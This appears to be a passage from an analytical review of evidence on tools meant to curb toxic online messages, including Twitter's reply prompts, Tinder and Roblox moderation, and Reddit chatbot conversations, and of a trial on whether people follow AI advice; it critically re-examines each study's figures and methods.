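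The objections also matter for effectiveness, because participants could not refuse the keyboard, which replaced their phone's own for the whole study. Suppose that, outside a study, one user in five kept it on and it stopped 60% of their toxic messages. If these users wrote as many toxic messages on average as everyone else, the total number of toxic messages would fall by 12%. The fall would be smaller if, as seems likely, it was mostly people who seldom wrote anything toxic who kept it on.

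Newer models could reduce some of the complaints about accuracy. A current language model that read the whole thread would often recognise that the swearing about a cheating partner was sympathetic. But it would also be reading messages from a friend who never agreed to use the keyboard. Running the model entirely on the phone, which Warner and colleagues could not do in 2022, would keep those messages off a company's servers, but it would not satisfy people who object to having their drafts judged at all.

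## Prompts shown before an offensive post is sent

People testing the keyboard replied to fictional relatives, but people in Twitter's experiment were replying to real users from their own accounts. For six weeks from 26 February 2021, a prompt appeared when someone pressed "Reply" to send a message that Twitter's software rated as offensive. It showed the text again and let the writer send it unchanged, edit it or delete it. Katsaros and colleagues wanted to catch people in a "hot state", when they might write something they would soon regret.

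The experiment recorded what more than 200,000 people did, but Katsaros and colleagues didn't ask users what they thought of the prompt, so it provides no evidence about acceptance or perceived effectiveness. The SpeakSoftly study has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Twitter paid for Katsaros and colleagues' experiment and employed all three researchers at the time.

### How Twitter chose replies and users

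The software used an algorithm based on BERT, an early Google language model, which Twitter had trained further on tweets labelled by people. It estimated how likely a reply was to contain harmful content such as threats, sexual harassment or personal attacks. Only replies could qualify for a prompt, and a reply did so if it scored above a set threshold, was in English and answered somebody else's tweet.

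Twitter randomised users only when they first wrote a qualifying reply, so everyone in the control group would otherwise have seen at least one prompt. The software still scored their replies and counted those that qualified, but showed no prompt. If Twitter had randomised all its users, the many who never write such replies would have diluted the difference between the groups.

This design also limits the result to people who had written at least one qualifying reply during the experiment. The 6% is the fall in the number of offensive replies these people sent. Gizmodo misread it as a share of users and estimated that over 7 million people might have decided to post less negative content.

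Twitter's uptake figure is more informative than most because users saw the prompt after they had pressed "Reply", so it is fairly clear that without the prompt they would have sent the message.

### What 100 prompts achieved

To find out what the revisions were like, Katsaros and colleagues compared the original and posted versions of 100 edited replies from the first week. Combining their labels with the log gives the following results for every 100 prompts:

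| What the user did | Replies |
|---|---|
| Sent the reply unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled it | 9 |
| Removed swearing or an attack | 8 |
| Disguised or abbreviated a swear word | 6 |
| Edited it without changing the offensive part | 5 |
| Replaced one attack with another | 2 |
| Added an attack | 1 |

Of the 31 replies that users revised or cancelled, only 17 were either made less offensive (8) or never sent (9). Users sent the other 14, of which 13 were about as offensive as before and one was slightly more offensive.

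The figure of 8 is approximate. With a sample of 100 edits, the true number could plausibly be from 6 to 10, and all three researchers chose the same label for only 69 of the edits. An edit can also count as "less offensive" and still be insulting. One of the researchers' examples removes a crude insult but still calls the other person a moron.

In a separate check, outside labellers read 1,113 edited replies without seeing the originals and judged 34% of them not toxic, or about 7 replies per 100 prompts. A few of these were probably not toxic before they were edited, since labellers had judged 5% of qualifying replies not toxic in the check before the experiment.

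Comparison with the control group implies that the prompts reduced offensive replies by about 44,000, or 6.4%. A company that had only the 31% uptake figure could have multiplied it by the roughly 213,000 prompts and claimed to have stopped 66,000 offensive replies, which is about 50% too high. It could also have announced that its prompts made people reconsider 31% of their offensive replies. Readers might easily have concluded that offensive replies fell by 31%, almost five times the 6.4% estimate.

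### Why the overall effect was so small

Most offensive replies did not qualify for a prompt. Users in the control group sent an average of 6.20 replies that scored above the threshold, but only 2.06 of these qualified. The limit of two prompts a day explains at least some of this gap, and Katsaros and colleagues do not explain the rest. Users revised or cancelled 31 replies per 100 prompts. Even if every one of these changes had removed the offence, the total number of offensive replies would have fallen by only about 10%.

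A rough calculation shows where the reduction probably came from. Prompted users wrote 1.94 qualifying replies on average, slightly fewer than the control group.

| Source of the reduction | Calculation | Fewer offensive replies per user |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled replies | 9% of 1.94 | 0.17 |
| Replies revised until they were no longer toxic | 7.5% of 1.94 | 0.15 |
| Qualifying replies that users never wrote | 2.06 − 1.94 | 0.12 |
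| Total | | 0.44 |

The estimate fits well with the experiment, which measured a reduction of 0.40 with a margin of error of about 0.15. However, the estimate is approximate because it mixes human judgments with the algorithm's.

There is little sign that the prompts made people more careful in their other replies. Subtracting the qualifying replies leaves about 4.1 other offensive replies per user in the control group and 4.2 in the prompted group. Showing more prompts might therefore have increased the overall effect, but it would also have annoyed people more, and they might have started dismissing the prompts automatically.

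### Repeat offences and replies received

After the first qualifying reply, 37.9% of the control group wrote a second, compared with 36.3% of the prompted group, a relative difference of 4.3%. The gap widened with each further reply. By the paper's own counts, 12.9% fewer prompted users than control users reached a fifth (8,232 against 9,450). Katsaros and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that this reduction was 20%, and Social Media Today quotes Twitter giving the same figure, but the counts don't support it.

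The gap can widen even if later prompts work no better than earlier ones, because users must write a second, third and fourth qualifying reply before a fifth, so small effects accumulate. Among users who had written two, the prompted group was 4% less likely to write a third, and among those who had written four, it was only 2% less likely to write a fifth. These comparisons are less reliable than the main one, because people who kept offending despite the prompts may differ from those who did so without them.

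Users also responded less as the prompts became familiar. They cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. People who went on to write five or more qualifying replies were as likely to cancel their first as people who wrote only one. Habitual offenders therefore did respond at first, although the effect wore off. Katsaros and colleagues suggest varying the wording and design to keep people's attention. Other researchers have tried a conversation after the offensive post instead of a prompt before it.

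The paper describes the fall in repeat offences as a "sustained change" in behaviour. The fall lasted for some part of the six weeks, but users continued to receive prompts throughout, so they may have been more careful only because they expected another one. To test whether they had formed a new habit, Twitter would have had to switch off the prompts and keep counting offensive posts.

The prompts didn't appear to discourage people from replying. Prompted users sent an average of 201 replies of any kind and the control group sent 199, a difference that could easily be chance. Users in both groups deleted about 18 tweets on average, so there was no evidence that prompts led to fewer regretted posts.

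Katsaros and colleagues measured the abuse that users received, which was the closest the experiment came to measuring an outcome. They looked at how people outside the experiment answered the qualifying replies. The algorithm rated 2.9% of answers to the prompted group as offensive, compared with 3.1% of answers to the control group (p = 0.02), or roughly one fewer offensive answer in every 500.

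This result has one advantage over the main one, because the people answering had no experience of the prompt and so no new reason to disguise their insults. But prompted users had cancelled some of their replies. If they tended to cancel the most provocative ones, the replies they did post would have drawn a smaller share of abusive answers even if the revisions had no effect. The result also doesn't show how much abuse each user received in total.

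### The figures Twitter announced first

In May 2021, a year before the study appeared, Twitter launched the prompts for everyone using it in English. MPR News' *Want to send a mean tweet?* (2021) reports the company's finding that 34% of prompted users revised or did not send their reply, and that people wrote about 11% fewer offensive replies after a first prompt. The study's figures are 31% and 6.4%.

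Changes to the software could explain the small difference in uptake. Twitter's *Tweeting with consideration* (2021) acknowledges that early versions sometimes prompted people unnecessarily because the software couldn't distinguish abuse from sarcasm and friendly banter. People may have been more willing to revise a reply when they hadn't meant to offend anyone.

The other two figures, 11% and 6.4%, may describe almost the same effect measured on different sets of replies. The 11% covers only what people wrote after their first prompt. In the published experiment, the prompted group wrote an average of 0.94 further qualifying replies, which is also 11% fewer than the control group's 1.06. The 6.4% covers all offensive replies, including the first qualifying one and the many that never qualified.

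This match may be a coincidence, because Twitter's announcement did not explain how it calculated the 11%. Tameez (2021) attributes the figure to experiments in 2020. The published experiment ended on 8 April 2021, so it had also finished before the announcement, although Twitter later dated it to "late 2021". Either way, 6.4% is the better estimate of how much less abuse these users sent.

Twitter kept promoting its uptake figures even when it had better evidence. In an article about the study, Twitter called it "promising" that people changed or deleted over 30% of prompted replies in the United States and around 47% in Brazil. It gave no figure for how much offensive replies fell in Brazil. The rate may have been higher in Brazil because people there found the prompt more persuasive, or because the Portuguese algorithm flagged more harmless replies, which people didn't mind rewording.

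### Insults that escape the algorithm

An imperfect algorithm can still measure a change in abuse. If it missed a third of all abuse in both groups, the percentage difference between them would stay about the same. But the prompt could teach people which words to avoid, and the algorithm would then miss more of the abuse in the prompted group.

Some Twitter users clearly tried to evade the algorithm. For every 100 prompts, users sent about 6 replies with a swear word abbreviated or disguised, for example with asterisks. If the algorithm missed all of these, they would account for 0.12 of the measured reduction of 0.40 offensive replies per user. That much evasion is unlikely, because cancellations, genuine revisions and unwritten replies already seem to explain the whole reduction. But users who learned to disguise a word from the start would have written fewer qualifying replies, which would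 have appeared in the results as better behaviour.

Evidence of this kind of learning comes from Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, which replaces forbidden text with hash signs. Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about 2 million chat messages from four games in 2024 and 2025. They found bullying, sexual messages and attempts to get personal information that the filter had missed.

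The researchers also followed 94 users whose messages the filter had masked before. These users tried code words, unusual spellings, numbers in place of letters and messages split across several lines, and refined their methods as they learned what got through. The researchers chose these users to find as many methods as possible, so the study doesn't show how common evasion is.

A stronger test of Twitter's prompt would use a random sample of all replies from both groups, including those the algorithm classified as harmless, and have someone else judge them. Only about 3% of the replies were offensive, so detecting the difference between the groups would take at least 80,000 replies from each. Reading that many would have been a huge job for people in 2021. A current language model could do most of it, with people checking a smaller sample.

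Error rates also vary between languages. Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reports that Roblox can catch up to 98% of attempts to share personal details in English chat but can't moderate Arabic effectively. A count of filtered messages could therefore make Arabic speakers look better behaved only because the filter misses more of what they write.

### Tinder's figures

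The dating app Tinder launched a similar prompt, called "Are You Sure?", in May 2021. Tinder's owner, Match Group, later added it to other dating apps, including Plenty of Fish. The companies have published several impressive figures, in Tinder (2021), Match Group (2023) and Match Group's undated web page *Safety*. Axios' *Tinder tries to curb offensive messages* (2021) reports another claim. No method has been published for any of these figures or for the claim in Axios.

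| Claim | Source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate language fell by more than 10% in early testing | Tinder | The comparison group and the length of the test |
| Prompted users edited or deleted the message 17% of the time | Match Group | Whether the edits made messages less offensive |
| Users edited or deleted more than 500 million messages | Match Group | The same, and the number of prompts |
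| Prompts on Plenty of Fish fell by 84% over time | Match Group | A control group, and any changes in the number of users or the detection software |
| Prompted users were less likely to be reported in the next month | Axios | The size of the difference, and whom they were compared with |

Match Group's press release says the prompt "prevented" the 500 million messages, but that figure includes every message that was edited. If users edited and cancelled messages as Twitter users did, about 225 million of them would still have been sent and been just as offensive as before.

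The total is also hard to reconcile with the company's other numbers. It works out at about 380 edited or deleted messages a minute between May 2021 and November 2023. According to Match Group's safety page, Tinder shows nearly 100 prompts a minute. If 17% of those led to an edit or deletion, that would be about 17 a minute. The two figures may cover different periods, and the total includes other apps, but the company doesn't explain the difference.

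Match Group takes the 84% fall on Plenty of Fish as a sign that users learned from the prompts. In Twitter's randomised experiment, qualifying replies fell by only 6%. The two apps are very different, but learning seems unlikely to explain most of such a large fall. People may have left the app, learned to avoid certain words or moved their conversations elsewhere.

The claim about reports is more interesting, because reports come from the people who receive the messages. But Tinder also has a feature called "Does This Bother You?", which asks recipients about messages that the software flags as suspicious. According to Axios, people who saw this question were 46% more likely to report inappropriate messages. Reports could therefore rise even if senders became more polite. An experiment on the senders' prompt would have to treat recipients the same way in both groups.

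In March 2026 Tinder upgraded both features from keyword detection to large language models that take tone and context into account, according to IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout* (2026). "Does This Bother You?" now also blurs a flagged message until the recipient chooses to see it. Tinder's announcement included no figures on how the new versions affect behaviour.

The upgrade should make it harder to get round the prompt with vague or coded language, but it also means results can't be compared directly with those from earlier years. A model that detects subtle disrespect may prompt more people even if nobody has become ruder. Tinder could correct for this by running the old and new software on the same sample of messages. The number of reports may also change, because some recipients will never uncover a blurred message and so will have less reason to report it.

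### When the system rewrites the message itself

Roblox has gone further and removed the choice. In May 2025 it began warning users who broke chat rules, and in March 2026 it announced that it would also rephrase their swearing automatically. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* gives the example "Hurry tf up!", which might become "Hurry up!". Previously, the filter would have shown only hash signs. Everyone in the chat sees a notice that the software has rephrased the message.

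In the same announcement, Roblox reports that experiments with warnings and time-outs in 2025 reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties resulting from abuse reports by 6%. It does not say how many users took part, how long the experiments lasted or what it compared them with. Roblox tested the warnings and time-outs together, so filtered messages could have fallen because time-outs stopped people from chatting, even if the warnings had no effect.

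The 5% fall in masked messages could also have happened because some users found spellings that the filter missed. Roblox had masked at least part of 4.3% of the messages in Kaushik and colleagues' data. If that is typical, the fall amounts to about two in every thousand messages, so only a few users would have had to evade the filter. The 6% fall in penalties is somewhat better evidence, because penalties follow complaints from other players, who can recognise a misspelled insult.

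Neither figure shows whether automatic rephrasing works. Uptake can't show this either, because users no longer choose between revising, cancelling and sending. The toxicity of the messages that other players see can't substitute for uptake, because it will fall whenever the software successfully rephrases offensive messages, even if users type exactly what they typed before.

The text that users originally type is a better measure, and Roblox should be able to use it, because it still treats a rephrased message as a violation. The company could randomly assign some users to rephrasing and others to hash signs, then count how often each group swears over the following weeks. Rephrasing could reduce swearing, since users may learn from seeing an acceptable version of their message. It could also increase swearing, because users no longer have to avoid it for teammates to be able to read an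 urgent message, such as a warning about a monster behind them.

Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior* describes two earlier experiments of this sort, in which Roblox compared shorter and longer suspensions among nearly 800,000 users. The researchers measured how many users broke the rules again, how often other players reported them and how much time they spent on the platform. Among first-time offenders, a one-day suspension reduced reoffending by 13% compared with a one-hour suspension. The effect faded over time but lasted at least three weeks, and playing time fell by no more than 2%. The same measures could be used to evaluate rephrasing.

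A platform that doesn't want to randomise its users can compare people whose messages scored just above and just below the threshold for action. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) did this for comments deleted by software. In the week after a first deletion, which came with a warning, users had 0.12 fewer later comments deleted or hidden than users just below the threshold, who averaged 0.23. They also wrote 4.6 fewer comments, against an average of 13. The number of deleted or hidden comments therefore fell by about half, but the rate per comment fell by only about a quarter, because users commented less. A study of rephrasing prompts would need to account for changes in how much people comment.

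Other players could judge whether the new wording keeps the sender's meaning, which matters if the original was an urgent warning or a joke between friends. Senders' views are harder to obtain from logs, but some will show that they reject the new wording by immediately retyping the original with a different spelling. Counting how often senders do this, and having people read a sample to exclude ordinary repetition, would be the closest substitute for the uptake figure.

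## A chatbot that talked with Reddit users about their toxic comments

Prompts like Twitter's are meant to make people reconsider a single reply. A conversation after an offensive comment could go further by getting the writer to think about why they post such things. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Taming toxic talk* on Reddit, a discussion site made up of volunteer-moderated communities. They recorded what people said to a chatbot and what those people posted over the next month. Many participants expressed regret, but the researchers could not detect any change in their behaviour.

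### Who received an invitation

Foote and colleagues approached the moderators of 58 communities, and seven communities agreed to take part. They ranged from r/unitedstatesofindia, with 464,000 members, to r/aww, a forum for pictures of cute animals, with 37 million. The moderators gave the researchers' software access to their log of removed comments.

The researchers invited only users who had had a comment removed by moderators or their automatic tools, and only if Perspective, the classifier behind the phone keyboard in *Key to Kindness*, had rated the same comment as toxic. The comment needed a toxicity score of at least 0.7 if a person had removed it and 0.85 if a tool had. Neither condition would be reliable alone, since moderators also remove off-topic comments and classifiers mistake friendly swearing for abuse. Some errors probably still got through. In a published random sample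 of ten qualifying comments, one has a score of 0.91 but looks like a joke about teaching a pet to swear.

The software invited 7,393 people without offering payment, and 893 (12%) agreed. After they agreed, it randomly assigned 553 of them to a chatbot and 340 to a control group. Everyone who agreed got a message saying that the chatbot might write to them, and the control group got no further messages.

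The researchers asked for consent first, so both groups consist of volunteers and the comparison is fair, but the result applies only to the sort of people who volunteer. The experiment also can't show whether the invitation itself had an effect, because the control group read it too. In the first wave, people learned from the invitation that an algorithm had flagged their comment as toxic, and that alone might have made some of them more careful.

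Foote and colleagues count a conversation for each of the 553 people in the chatbot groups, but 96 of them never answered the opening question. The behaviour comparison rightly includes these 96 people, which makes it an intention-to-treat comparison.

### Five chatbots in two waves

| Wave | Chatbot | Approach | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (August to December 2023) | Default | Explained why the comment was inappropriate | 106 |
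| First | Narrative | Told stories about the dangers of toxic comments and the benefits of changing | 98 |
| First | Norms | Pointed to the community's rules and to the majority who never post toxic comments | 101 |
| Second (December 2023 to April 2024) | Productive conversations | Opened by asking what makes online conversations productive or unproductive | 135 |
| Second | Not proud | Opened by asking whether the person had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of | 113 |

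In the first wave, the chatbot began by quoting the removed comment and asking, "Why do you think you wrote that?" Many people became defensive or found it condescending, so for the second wave the researchers wrote a new invitation that only asked whether the person would talk about how they interacted on Reddit, without mentioning a removed comment. They also instructed the chatbot to be casual and friendly, to avoid judging people, and not to focus on specific comments. The two chatbots in the second wave shared these instructions and differed only in their opening question.

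Early participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and later ones to GPT-4. Because the waves differed in many ways and participants weren't randomly assigned to them, a difference between waves could have several causes. The main comparisons avoid this problem because each wave had its own control group.

### What people said

Half of the conversations had three or fewer messages from each side. The researchers read every conversation in which the user replied to the chatbot, and recorded whether it contained hostility or self-reflection.

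| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to take part | 396 of 1,995 (20%) | 497 of 5,398 (9%) |
| Conversations with reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |

One participant blamed the man they had insulted, but after the chatbot suggested alternatives they admitted that they had "said something I shouldn't have". Another found the conversation cathartic and promised to "spread less toxicity online". Several asked for advice and thanked the chatbot for it. One asked whether the bot's "actual purpose" was "to piss me off", and others tried to trick it, swore at it or complained about Reddit's moderators.

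The published reflection percentages combine people who only reflected on their behaviour with people who were also open to changing it, so they do not show how many intended to change. The researchers had labelled the two groups separately. As an example of reflection, they quote a participant who enjoyed being able to "vent out vitriol" from the safety of a keyboard. Foote and colleagues write that a number of conversations showed openness to change, but do not say how many.

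The opening questions probably explain part of the rise in reflection. Users who describe a time they weren't proud of themselves are reflecting almost by definition, whereas users who are asked why they wrote a particular insult may defend it instead.

The transcripts also do not show that the chatbot made anyone remorseful. Many participants said they already knew their behaviour was wrong, and nobody asked the control group, whose members might have expressed just as much regret.

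### What people did in the next four weeks

Foote and colleagues collected each participant's public comments from the four weeks before and the four weeks after the comment's removal. They also checked whether moderators removed any further comments and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account. The table compares everyone assigned to a chatbot with the control group. The first four rows are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean less toxicity or activity.

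| Measure | First wave (95% interval) | Second wave (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity score | −0.09 (−0.32 to 0.15) | 0.05 (−0.13 to 0.22) |
| Share of comments scored as toxic | −0.04 (−0.28 to 0.19) | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) |
| Comments across Reddit | 0.04 (−0.20 to 0.27) | 0.05 (−0.10 to 0.19) |
| Comments in the same community | 0.08 (−0.15 to 0.32) | −0.05 (−0.22 to 0.12) |
| Had another comment removed (percentage points) | −2.4 (−13.2 to 8.4) | 0.2 (−8.0 to 8.5) |
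| Suspended (percentage points) | Not measured | −0.8 (−6.3 to 4.6) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, nor is the difference between any single chatbot and its control group. The chatbots didn't drive people away from Reddit or measurably improve their behaviour.

The study could have missed a useful effect, though. In the first wave, about 70% of the control group had another comment removed within four weeks, and the interval allows for a fall to about 57% with a chatbot. In the second wave, the interval allows for a fall from 58% to 50%. About 10% of the second wave's control group lost their accounts, and the chatbots could have more than halved that share without the researchers detecting it.

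Twitter's prompts reduced the share of users who wrote a second qualifying reply by about 4%. A similar effect on removed comments on Reddit would be a difference of roughly three percentage points. The researchers would have needed about 4,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At the same response rate, they would have had to send about 68,000 invitations in total.

The results rule out a large effect on toxicity. When the two waves are combined, with more weight on the more precise one, the difference in average toxicity is almost exactly zero, with an interval of about 0.14 standard deviations either way. The estimates for individual chatbots are less precise, because each had only about 100 people. People who talked to the narrative chatbot were 7 percentage points less likely to have another comment removed, but the interval runs from 20 points less likely to 6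 points more likely.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two larger trials on the neighbourhood platform Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. Hiding offensive content or showing it less prominently changed how much of it people saw, but not how often they visited or what they posted. Because the trials were so large, any undetected effect is probably very small.

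### Why remorse didn't show up as better behaviour

One possible explanation is that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted (social desirability). The chatbot introduced itself as the work of university researchers and said it was there to help people communicate better, so the desired answers were easy to guess. This didn't influence everyone, since about a fifth of the conversations contained hostility. But the people who swore at the chatbot were mostly not the ones who apologised, so their rudeness doesn't show that the apologies were sincere.

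In a follow-up analysis, the researchers compared participants whose conversations contained reflection with others who had talked to a chatbot. The participants who reflected did not become less toxic. Relative to the others, their average toxicity increased by 0.12 standard deviations in the first wave (interval −0.23 to 0.47) and by 0.06 in the second (−0.32 to 0.44). These results are consistent with insincere remorse, but also with sincere people failing to keep their promises.

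Foote and colleagues think that people who already knew they were behaving badly may have had trouble following through. This is plausible, because they may not be thinking about the conversation when their next argument starts. But the usual gap between intention and behaviour is too small to explain the result. The average improvement in Webb and Sheeran's experiments was 0.36 standard deviations, and an improvement that large lies outside both waves' intervals for average toxicity. Either the conversations hardly changed people's intentions, or those intentions were unusually hard to act on. A survey of both groups, sent by someone unconnected with the chatbot, could help show which.

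Alternatively, people may have become kinder in ways the researchers didn't measure. A private apology, an upvote or a patient answer to a beginner would hardly affect a toxicity score. None of the follow-up analyses tests this. However, someone who replaced insults with friendly comments would have lowered their average toxicity, and moderators would have had fewer comments to remove. The explanation therefore works only for people who acted kindly more often but were no less abusive. The researchers have the participants' public comments, so they could check them for apologies and helpful answers.

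Another possible explanation is that the chatbots helped some people and provoked others, but Foote and colleagues conclude that this is unlikely to be the main reason for their result. If it were, one would expect behaviour to get worse after hostile conversations and better after reflective ones, but neither predicted a significant change. In the first wave, people who had been hostile became slightly less toxic, if anything (−0.18 standard deviations, interval −0.44 to 0.08).

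That is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because the intervals are wide and the control group had no conversations to sort into hostile and reflective ones. A better test would compare the randomly assigned groups. If chatbots made some people's comments much less toxic and other people's much more toxic, the changes should usually vary more among people assigned a chatbot than in the control group, even if the average change were the same in both. The researchers could check this with the data they already have.

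*Taming toxic talk* favours the explanation that the people who had good conversations rarely posted toxic comments to begin with, so there was little to improve. Earlier toxicity predicted hostile conversations, but users one standard deviation above the average were only 7 or 8 percentage points more likely to be hostile than users one standard deviation below it. The paper reports this difference as a 0.801 increase in probability, or 80 points, but that number is a coefficient on the statistical software's internal scale, and converting it back gives the smaller figure. Earlier toxicity, activity and community together explained less than 5% of the variation in hostility.

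The explanation requires both that hostile users were more toxic and that reflective users were less toxic. The estimate for reflective users points that way but isn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). Most participants also had plenty of room to improve, since so many people in the control groups had another comment removed within a month. In the first wave, people who had reflected were, if anything, more likely to have another comment removed than others who had talked to a chatbot (by 13 percentage points, interval −5 to 30). Moderators may have removed some of those comments for other reasons, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that reflective users seldom offended.

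### Why the more popular invitation led to worse conversations

The first invitation got twice the response of the second, but the conversations that followed were much more hostile. People who think their comment has just been removed unfairly have a strong reason to answer a message about it, and they probably hope to argue their case. But the chatbot can't restore the comment and keeps explaining what was wrong with it. Participants in the first wave often justified themselves, and many complained that the chatbot lacked the context to judge.

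An invitation to talk about online behaviour in general offers nothing to people with a grievance. Those who accept it are more likely to be curious about the subject, or at least calmer. They may also care less. About a quarter of the people assigned to a chatbot in the second wave never answered its opening question, compared with 11% in the first.

The percentages of good and bad conversations don't account for how many people volunteered in response to each invitation. The next table shows the estimated outcomes per 1,000 invitations if every volunteer had received a chatbot.

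| Per 1,000 people invited | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to take part | 198 | 92 |
| Answered the chatbot | 177 | 69 |
| Had a conversation with hostility | 51 | 8 |
| Had a conversation with reflection | 21 | 23 |

The first invitation drew over 100 more respondents than the second. The number of reflective conversations was no higher, but there were over 40 more hostile ones. If every extra reply costs money or annoys someone, the second invitation was clearly better. But the chatbots also differed, and a gentler one might have prompted more reflection among the people who answered the first invitation. Randomly pairing each invitation with each chatbot would separate the two effects. The researchers' software can already do this, according to *Reddit Conversation Laboratory*, a paper that describes it.

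The first invitation had a higher response rate, but that doesn't mean people were more accepting of the chatbot. Replying "yes" is a form of uptake, and people may do it because they welcome the chatbot or because they want to tell it off. Silence doesn't necessarily mean rejection either, since some of the 88% who didn't take part may never have read the message. Response rates also depend on the sender. These invitations came through the moderators' official channel, and *Reddit Conversation Laboratory* advises against ordinary direct messages because users are less likely to see them and more likely to report them as spam.

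Foote and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the chatbot or say whether they would talk to it again, so the experiment has no measure of acceptance. The closest evidence is the thanks and complaints in the transcripts, which come only from people who agreed to talk.

### Newer models and newer field tests

A current model would probably hold better conversations than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, but that wouldn't guarantee better behaviour. Reflection almost tripled between the first wave and the second, but behaviour in the second wave was still no better than in the control group.

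There is good evidence that talking to newer models can affect what people do immediately afterwards. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues paid 14,779 British adults to talk to models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about a political cause for about seven minutes. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI did better than professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

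Signing a petition takes a minute, though, and the website was one click away, whereas Reddit users would have had to restrain themselves repeatedly for a month, in arguments that the chatbot had no information about. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The equivalent on Reddit would be people who already wanted to be kinder, and they may need help just as they are about to post.

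The same experiments give another reason to distrust what people say. The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but of eight strategies it raised signing the least (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a combination of all of them). The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was close to zero across 15 versions in one experiment and weak across eight in the other. With so few versions to compare, a moderate correlation remains possible.

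Other researchers have replied to offenders in public without inviting them first. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, did this on X (formerly Twitter) in June and July 2024. They randomly assigned 2,664 people who had posted hateful content to receive either no reply or one of four kinds of reply. Each reply either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences, and was either a standard text or one that Meta's Llama 3 had tailored to the post.

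Over the next two weeks, people in the control group wrote an average of nine hateful posts, and those who received the standard warning wrote about one fewer (p = 0.02). The tailored replies did not significantly reduce hateful posts, and people who received a tailored appeal to empathy were less likely to delete the original post. Bär and colleagues compared four kinds of reply with the control group on three measures, so the drop in hateful posts, the lower deletion rate or both could easily be due to chance. When they tested the texts on 500 people beforehand, the tailored and standard versions were recognised as warnings equally often, which gave no reason to expect one to work better than the other.

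Tailoring looks better in studies that rely on ratings. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) evaluated the perceived quality of messages that a language model adapted to the user, the conversation and the community. These messages differed from those in the experiment on X, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

The most encouraging recent result comes from a randomised trial on Reddit. In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026), software replied to insulting comments using one of five ways of calming a conflict. The replies could reduce the rate of insults. Those that expressed appreciation worked best, but some of the other approaches did not work well.

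Friendly gestures from a bot don't always have a positive effect. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave Reddit users symbolic awards, some of them with praise for their reasoning, sensitivity or integrity. The awards did not make people more active, and when a bot explained that the award was a lottery prize, recipients could become less active. Hemphill and colleagues' experiment, unlike this one, targeted people who had posted insults, and it measured the behaviour that the replies were meant to change. A public reply can also reach people who would never accept an invitation to a private chat.

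## Personal advice from a chatbot, followed up weeks later

Foote and colleagues could see what people posted publicly on Reddit after talking to a chatbot, but there is usually no record of whether someone follows a chatbot's advice to go to bed earlier or speak to their manager. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people two to three weeks after receiving such advice whether they had followed it. Three-quarters said yes, but so did more than half of a control group that had only talked about hobbies.

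### Eight ways of giving advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran the trial in July 2025 with 2,302 British adults. They filled in questionnaires about their well-being, then chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. They answered 16 questions, such as "Do you often have difficulty sleeping?" and "Are you overdue for promotion?", to help them settle on a problem.

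The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups of about 256 for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups received advice on their problem. The chatbot's instructions varied in three ways, and each of these groups had a different combination.

| Factor | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keep the user safe (no further detail) | Give evidence-based advice, check whether it might be unsuitable, and refer the user to experts or helplines where needed |
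| Actionability | Give any helpful advice, as a good friend would | Give specific steps, as a skilled counsellor would |
| Personal information | The user's topic and their answer to a question about it | The same, plus their demographic details and questionnaire answers |

The ninth group talked about a hobby or interest. In every group, a second AI model checked the chatbot's messages and had the chatbot rewrite any that seemed harmful. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, with no sign that dropout differed between groups.

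### Why the control group matters

In the advice groups, 75.6% of people reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The difference is 16 percentage points, with an interval from 10 to 22.

The 16-point difference between the groups is better evidence of what discussing a personal problem added than the 75.6% alone. The chatbot gave the hobby group advice too, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, and a gardener who tried a suggested variety of tomato could truthfully say yes. Others may have said yes because they would have done the same thing anyway, or because they wanted to seem cooperative. People who talked about their sleep or their job could have had the same reasons, so the 75.6% should not be read as the share of people whose behaviour changed because of a single conversation.

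Even so, the gap may not mean that people found personal advice more persuasive. The advice groups received more suggestions, and someone who acted on only one could say yes. If each suggestion had a 10% chance of being followed, someone who received nine would have a 61% chance of following at least one, and someone who received 13 would have a 75% chance. The number of suggestions alone could produce a gap like the one in the trial.

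False reports can also distort the gap between the two groups. If half of the people who did nothing in each group said yes anyway, the true rates would be 51% and 19%, and the true gap would be twice the reported 16 points. But people may be more embarrassed to admit doing nothing about a serious problem than about a hobby, in which case the true gap could be smaller than reported.

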